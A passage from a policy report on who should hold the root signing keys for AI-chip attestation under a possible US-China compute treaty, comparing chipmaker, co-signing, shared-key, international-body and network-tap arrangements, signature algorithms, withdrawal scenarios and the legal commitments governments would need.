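Caliptra allows a compromise. CHIPS Alliance requires both the chipmaker and the chip's owner to sign Caliptra's own firmware. If the chip's fuses hold a hash of the owner's key, the chip will start only firmware that has both signatures. A treaty could give the owner's role to the monitor, which would review each update before signing it. Neither the chipmaker nor the monitor could then install a dishonest update alone.

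Several states could share the owner's role by using a threshold key, because the chip would verify the result as an ordinary signature. But whoever held the role could also block urgent repairs, so the treaty would need a deadline for reviews. The company that runs the data centre would lose a control that Caliptra's designers intended it to have.

OpenTitan's division of powers suits a treaty less well. The maker signs the first stage of updatable firmware and the owner signs later stages, so the maker alone controls code that runs before the owner's. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* also requires the maker or the previous owner to endorse a new owner's key, so a monitor could not become the owner without the consent of one of them.

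### Products that accept outside certificates

Customers can add their own certificate chains to NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 network card and BlueField-3 networking processor, according to NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. NVIDIA's own device certificate stays in write-protected memory. As of March 2026, NVIDIA's external root-of-trust controllers still did not accept outside certificates.

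The restriction on the controllers does not have to stop a state, because the state can keep its certificates on its own computers. NVIDIA's exclusive control of firmware is a greater obstacle because the chip enforces it.

Open designs would make outside review easier. Caliptra's hardware design and firmware are public, and CHIPS Alliance intends chipmakers to adopt them without modification in data-centre products, including GPUs. If NVIDIA and Huawei both used Caliptra, one review could serve both sides. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* lets an owner certify a chip's identity under the owner's root. It calls for the owner to keep a registry linking the maker's certificates to the owner's, so that the owner can respond if the maker revokes one.

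But an open block does not make the whole chip open. Caliptra's specification leaves out factory security, the physical layout of the finished chip and attacks that involve opening its package. Baker and colleagues warn that a monitor would have to confirm that the root of trust is properly connected to the rest of the chip and is not a decoy. The chipmaker would therefore also have to disclose some of the surrounding circuits.

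Chipmakers guard their chip designs closely. Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure may harm them less than it seems, because thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the leading AI chip designs. NVIDIA could fairly answer that one competitor's theft is no reason to show the designs to every competitor. Reviewers could instead examine the designs under supervision, but a rival state would have to trust the reviewers.

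Even full disclosure might not satisfy a suspicious state, because a published design can contain a subtle weakness. Aarne and Petrie think such states may insist on a new design, developed jointly, with a written justification for every choice. A choice that made sense only as a backdoor would then be hard to defend. Joint development would also let the parties plan for attacks by hostile governments from the start, whereas commercial security features usually face weaker attackers and are developed on tight release schedules.

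### Development time and chips already sold

Changing who signs the certificates would take much less engineering than adding new security hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the hardware changeover would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from April 2025. That includes one to four years for chipmakers to change all the leading designs, and the rest is for older chips to stop being useful for frontier AI. If work began in December 2026 instead, the changeover would end between about August 2030 and late 2034.

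*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) cites an earlier estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years. It says that on-chip computation counters that could support a treaty still need research. Petrie and Aarne's target of large-scale flexHEG deployment by 2027 therefore looks very ambitious.

Some features could arrive sooner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that some may need only firmware or driver updates, because existing chips already have secure boot and related features. The chipmaker would still have to sign these updates, and they would be subject to any weaknesses in the hardware.

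Chips already in use are harder to deal with, since inspectors would first have to find them. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' sales records and any government registries. They expect the census to cover most chips, since a few multinational companies own the vast majority. Chipmakers would have to reveal their customers, and a government could order a company to falsify its records.

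Replacing the 20.2 million frontier chips counted in *How to Catch a GPU* would cost about $600 billion at $30,000 per chip. That price comes from Baker and colleagues, who calculate that 4 million new H100s would cost $120 billion.

A retrofit would be cheaper. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing a server's network card with a secure version that can observe the data passing through it. Foreign observers could watch the new card being provisioned, so the monitor would not have to rely on a key that somebody might have copied years ago. An enclosure would have to stop the host from disconnecting the card, and the card would miss any traffic that did not pass through it.

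The table lists what each arrangement would require of chipmakers. Its entries are inferences from the mechanisms and estimates above, since no company has agreed to any of these requirements.

| Arrangement | Hardware changes | Access | Disclosure of designs | Delay | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker keeps the root | None to begin | None, unless the treaty adds inspections | None to begin, but the monitor would want to review the firmware | Almost none | Existing certificates stay in use |
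| States co-sign | None for certificates; new chips may be needed for jointly signed firmware | Observers from each signing state that wants its own evidence | Security block, its connections, firmware and provisioning software | Time to place observers; one to four years for new designs | Inspectors certify keys on site but cannot rule out old copies |
| States share one key | The same as for co-signing | Observers from enough states to form a quorum | The same as for co-signing | The same, plus time to set up the shared key | A quorum certifies keys after inspections, with the same risk of old copies |
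| International body holds the root | The same as for co-signing | One team of inspectors | The same, but the body could keep the designs confidential | Time to recruit and train inspectors; one to four years for new designs | The body's inspectors certify keys, with the same risk of old copies |
| No common root | None to AI chips if network taps are enough; new units for paired security processors | None to AI chip factories for taps; both blocs build parts for paired processors | Little for taps; a shared specification for paired processors | Weeks or months to deploy finished taps, on Cankaya's target; years for paired processors | Taps can cover them without using their keys |

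## What each arrangement demands of governments

Under every arrangement, either a rival could certify chips over a government's objection, or it could halt certification by refusing to sign. No voting threshold removes both risks, so each government has to decide which one it would rather accept.

Aarne and Petrie analyse a closely related choice about rules rather than certificates. The flexHEG units they describe could enforce limits on an AI chip as well as report on its use. Those limits would be part of the unit's firmware, so whoever signed a firmware update would set the rules for every chip that installed it.

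### Who would approve new rules

Aarne and Petrie's basic design gives a veto to each of a few "approvers", probably major states or blocs. The factory loads the approvers' public keys into each unit, which then accepts an update only if every approver has signed it. Each update expires after a set time (three months in their example), and a unit locks if it has not received a new one by then. To stop one government from shutting down all the units, a majority of approvers can postpone the current update's expiry.

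Unanimity lets each approver block rules aimed at it. But a new restriction can't take effect until the government least worried about AI agrees, and every extra approver slows agreement. Smaller states would have little reason to join a system run by a few large ones, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that the smaller states act together as a single approver.

The main alternative is to let any *k* of *n* votes pass an update. Members could then combine against one country, for example by slowing down a type of chip used mainly there, or by pressing a leading AI developer to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to bargain for enough votes to block such updates. But some governments might want a majority to be able to restrain a dominant state, even at the risk of becoming the target themselves.

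Updates expire so that everyone has to install the new rules. Otherwise a state could wait until its rivals had installed a restriction and then be the only one still able to break it. But if negotiators couldn't agree on the next update, every chip would lock when the current one expired. An approver that had secretly learned to bypass the units on its own chips could deliberately disable everyone else's by refusing all updates.

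Extensions solve that problem but allow another kind of cheating. Suppose all the approvers sign a stricter update, but one signature is enough to extend the old rules. One government could then secretly sign an extension and keep using the old rules in some of its data centres, where the chips could not detect that a stricter version existed.

Aarne and Petrie consider three remedies, none of them complete:

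- Extensions could need more signatures. With three blocs, a majority is two, so any two blocs could refuse an extension and make demands of the third.
- Chips could attest to the version they are running. A government could still claim that some chips had been lost in transit and move them to a secret site.
- Each approver could keep its signing key in a flexHEG processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting updates. How this would work in detail still needs research.

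They also consider the case for welcoming vetoes. If AI development could endanger everyone, perhaps it should continue only with every major state's consent. States could accept this more easily if a deadlock stopped only research, while chips that ran existing services fell back on fixed baseline rules. However, Aarne and Petrie think such a fallback would be very hard to build into early units.

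### What carries over to device certificates

When states sign firmware jointly, this analysis applies directly. Certificates are different, and most of the differences make a veto easier to tolerate.

An expired rule update stops every chip, but a refused certificate affects only the chip that needs it. A refusal is also easier to challenge, because the disagreement is about whether a key is in a particular chip rather than whether a rule is fair. A treaty could give a government 30 days to explain why it would not sign, then send neutral inspectors to test the chip. This would not settle every case, because an obstructive government could always claim that a copy of the key might exist elsewhere.

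Requiring unanimity also favours the most permissive government for new restrictions and the most suspicious one for certificates. Chips keep running under the old, looser rules until every approver agrees to a new restriction, whereas a chip has no certificate until every signer agrees to issue one.

A secretly signed certificate is less useful to a cheat than a secretly signed flexHEG update. A flexHEG unit in a hidden data centre checks updates itself and cannot look up what else the approvers have signed. The monitor's checker validates certificates, and it can reject any that are missing from a transparency log.

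Expiry dates on certificates would be dangerous because any signer with a veto could block renewals. If certificates expired every three months, that signer could end the verification of all existing chips within that time. Negotiators who wanted regular inspections could require both rivals to sign a chip's first certificate but let a majority of members renew it, as in Aarne and Petrie's extensions.

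### When a state leaves

Suppose seven states, including the United States and China, have joined a treaty. American data centres hold 100,000 certified chips and add 5,000 a month. China then withdraws and refuses to sign for new chips.

China would no longer have to limit its AI training, and the United States would probably reconsider its own limits. The signing arrangement would affect how much time the remaining members had to respond. The table assumes that these members want to continue.

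| Arrangement | Old chips | New chips | The treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker keeps the root | Certificates stay valid | NVIDIA keeps certifying; China could order Huawei to stop | Continues, but members with Huawei chips lose track of new ones |
| States co-sign | China can revoke only its own signatures | The others can still sign | Continues, after an amendment if the rule required every signature |
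| States share a key and China has a veto | Certificates stay valid | Nobody can certify them with the old key | Members must create a new key and load it into every checker |
| States share a key and China has no veto | Certificates stay valid | The others keep signing | Members replace their shares so that China's no longer works with them |
| International body holds the root | Certificates stay valid | The body keeps signing, but loses access to Chinese factories | Continues with a smaller budget |
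| No common root | Earlier records remain usable | Other members' taps can cover them, except in China | Continues, but anyone who relied on Chinese taps needs another supplier |

If China had a veto and used it, new American chips would go without certificates until the members replaced the key. After a year, 60,000 of 160,000 chips (37.5%) would lack them. If the new chips were twice as fast as the old ones, they would supply about 55% of the computing power. Verification would therefore weaken over months, which leaves time for diplomacy.

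A veto over firmware would be much more disruptive. If the chips' circuits contained a public key, and signing firmware for it required China's share of the private key, China could stop the other members from fixing security flaws in chips they already owned. If the firmware also expired every three months, those chips would lock without China's approval unless the treaty let a majority extend the expiry date.

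The chipmaker's arrangement looks sturdy in the table only because the state that leaves there is China. If the United States left, it could order NVIDIA to stop certifying new chips everywhere and to revoke the existing certificates. Other members could ignore the revocations and keep using their stored copies of the certificates, but they would have none for new NVIDIA chips.

A notice period would help. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty required six. If a departing state had to keep signing for six months, its signatures would cover another 30,000 chips in this example. The members could also prepare a replacement root key in advance and load its public half into their checkers. They would have to agree to use it only after a formal withdrawal, because otherwise they could activate it whenever they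 wanted to get around a veto.

### Choosing a signature algorithm

Governments also have to agree on the root's signature algorithm. Anyone who can break the algorithm can calculate the private key from the public one and then forge certificates without any quorum's approval. A state will not want to depend on a rival's algorithm if it suspects the rival knows of a hidden weakness in it.

The NSA's CNSA 2.0 suite lists the algorithms approved for US national security systems. China has the SM family, with SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption. Both countries have reasons to prefer their own algorithms. Besides Dual_EC_DRBG, Aarne and Petrie mention DES, an older American encryption standard that people suspected the NSA of weakening.

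The table compares the main candidates. The sizes for the last three rows come from D'Onghia and Lioy (2026), in *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*.

| Method | Standardised by | Basis of its security | Signature size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | NIST | Elliptic curves | 64–96 bytes at common sizes |
| SM2 | China | Elliptic curves | 64 bytes |
| ML-DSA | NIST | Lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions | 2.4–4.6 kB |
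| SLH-DSA | NIST | Hash functions | 7.9–49.9 kB |
| LMS and XMSS | IETF | Hash functions | 2.5–12 kB |

A large quantum computer would break ECDSA and SM2, so accepting either would be a temporary concession. ML-DSA may be easier for China to accept than earlier American standards, because NIST chose it in an open competition and its designers worked mostly in Europe. But China invited proposals for post-quantum algorithms in 2025 and may prefer to wait for its own standards.

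Co-signing requires the smallest concession, since each government can certify chips with its own algorithm. Agreeing on how the chip signs its reports is harder, because both sides have to trust the method. The chip could sign each report twice, once with each side's method, so that a forger would have to break both. An international body could also put two signatures on each certificate. States that shared one key would have to agree on one algorithm with a workable threshold version. Without a common root, each side's network taps could sign in their own way, but the two sides would need hashes computed with the same function to compare them. They could compute one set with an American hash function and another with China's SM3.

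### The weaknesses announced in late 2026

Two announcements in late 2026 made this choice more urgent. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers of results on lattices by an internal Claude model, the main one being a faster quantum attack on certain lattice problems. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, a panel of cryptographers (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) found that the attack does not break ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum methods. On 3 December, NIST said it remained confident in its standards.

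In the other announcement, a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were mathematical and had always existed. The companies had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public, but they moved their own switch to those standards forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

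US agencies had already responded on 2 December with statements that were hard to reconcile. Three federal bodies, including the NSA, saw no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" (The Rupture Brief, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed*). The NSA told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum methods and to build systems that can change algorithms easily (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). It advised organisations to start by listing the cryptography they use (R Street Institute, 2026, *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?*). Britain's cybersecurity agency, which US officials had briefed, confirmed that the discoveries were new and valid (The Record, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption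 threat*).

Nobody has publicly named the affected algorithms, so it is not publicly known whether they include elliptic curves, which both NVIDIA's H100 certificates and SM2 depend on. The secrecy may matter as much to a treaty as the flaws, because two American companies and the US government know of weaknesses that Chinese officials may be unable to identify. A treaty could require its members to warn one another about flaws in the algorithms it uses, but a government that wanted to exploit a flaw would stay silent. Requiring two unrelated kinds of signature would protect members better.

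### A root key for decades

A treaty's root key might have to last for decades, and the late-2026 findings show that an algorithm can fail with little public warning. The parties could replace a public key in their checkers, but not one fixed in a chip's circuits. The NSA has similarly warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*).

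D'Onghia and Lioy favour hash-based signatures for firmware and other long-lived uses, because cryptographers have studied hash functions for longer than lattices. The public keys are 32 to 64 bytes, small enough to store permanently in a chip. The signer, not the chip, has to keep track of the one-time keys in LMS and XMSS. Several states could use Haystack to share such a key. In principle, they could also run these methods with the Chinese hash function SM3, which would make the concession smaller for China.

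If the root's signing algorithm failed, members could still trust certificates that a transparency log showed were issued before the failure. But they would need to know when forgery became possible, and Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. The log also could not protect the chips' reports if the chips' own algorithm failed, because anyone could work out a chip's private key from the public key in its certificate and sign false reports. Chips that must stay verifiable for years therefore need a second signing key that relies on different mathematics, or a safe way to install one.

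### Promises that governments would have to make

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and verify the limits by tracking chips. We mostly have to infer from older treaties what governments would need to promise about root signers under such a treaty.

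The ABM Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from interfering with each other's means of verification, such as satellites. A similar clause could forbid governments from attacking a signer's equipment or ordering a signer to issue, refuse or revoke a certificate outside the agreed procedure. Governments would also need domestic laws that void such orders and protect employees who report them. The clause could not prevent a secret order, but it would give the other members agreed grounds to respond if one was discovered.

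An international body would need legal immunity, so that the state hosting its key could not search the building or demand the key through the courts. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspection organisation similar protection. Immunity could also protect a dishonest employee, so the body would need the power to waive it. Its funding should come from fixed contributions, with a reserve that covers at least a year of costs. Otherwise a large contributor could stop certification by withholding its payments.

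Inspectors need access to factories and data centres, except in the simplest version of the chipmaker's arrangement. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a government reject individual inspectors in advance, which helps keep out suspected spies. Access is harder to arrange in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of NVIDIA's chips. China does not recognise Taiwan as a state, and Taiwan is unlikely to welcome Chinese officials into its most valuable factories. An international body could send inspectors from third countries, or NVIDIA could make access a condition of its contract with TSMC. Inspectors could also certify the chips on delivery, if the members accepted the risk that someone had already copied the chips' keys.

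Export controls would also be an obstacle. Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it, so a Chinese observer on NVIDIA's provisioning line might need a licence. The system without a common root would require the United States to put its own computers in Chinese data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that NVIDIA's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). An audit cluster might need faster chips than that, so the treaty would have to exempt sealed equipment that the monitor owned.

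China would have to make exceptions as well. In September, Chinese customs was still blocking H200s that Washington had licensed for sale, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Customs officers could hold up a network tap in the same way.

### The US-China talks

By early December 2026, the United States and China were holding talks on AI, but public accounts of the talks do not mention verification. The two leaders discussed AI safety in Beijing in May but signed nothing. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, they agreed to start a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)).

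On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would also share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)). A week later, neither government had publicly said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

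Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how that would work by 28 November. The leaders were due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and tariffs were the main unresolved issue.

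An incident channel doesn't require either side to trust the other's chips, because each government decides what to report. Researchers have gone further than the officials. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), by a group that includes scholars from both countries, discusses ways to turn AI commitments into claims that a rival can check. It calls for more research and testing, and for talks with public authorities and industry.

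### Demands by arrangement

No government has agreed to any of the demands in the table, which are inferences from the mechanisms and precedents above.

| Arrangement | Danger a government must accept | Main legal commitments | Algorithm | Export-control exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker keeps the root | The chipmaker's government can forge, refuse or revoke certificates | No secret orders to chipmakers | Each company's choice | Few, unless inspectors visit factories |
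| States co-sign | A rival can refuse to sign for new chips | Deadlines for refusals; access for each state's inspectors | Each state can use its own for certificates | Technical information for foreign observers |
| States share one key | A veto for its rival, or the chance of being outvoted | Rules for withdrawal and replacing the key; access for enough states to form a quorum | One that all members accept | The same as for co-signing |
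| International body holds the root | The body may make mistakes or come under a rival's influence | Immunity, secure funding and access for the body's inspectors | The body can sign with two | Technical information for the body's staff |
| No common root | A rival's equipment inside its data centres | Protection for taps and audit rooms; access to the buildings | Each side can use its own, with two sets of hashes | Taps and audit computers in both directions |
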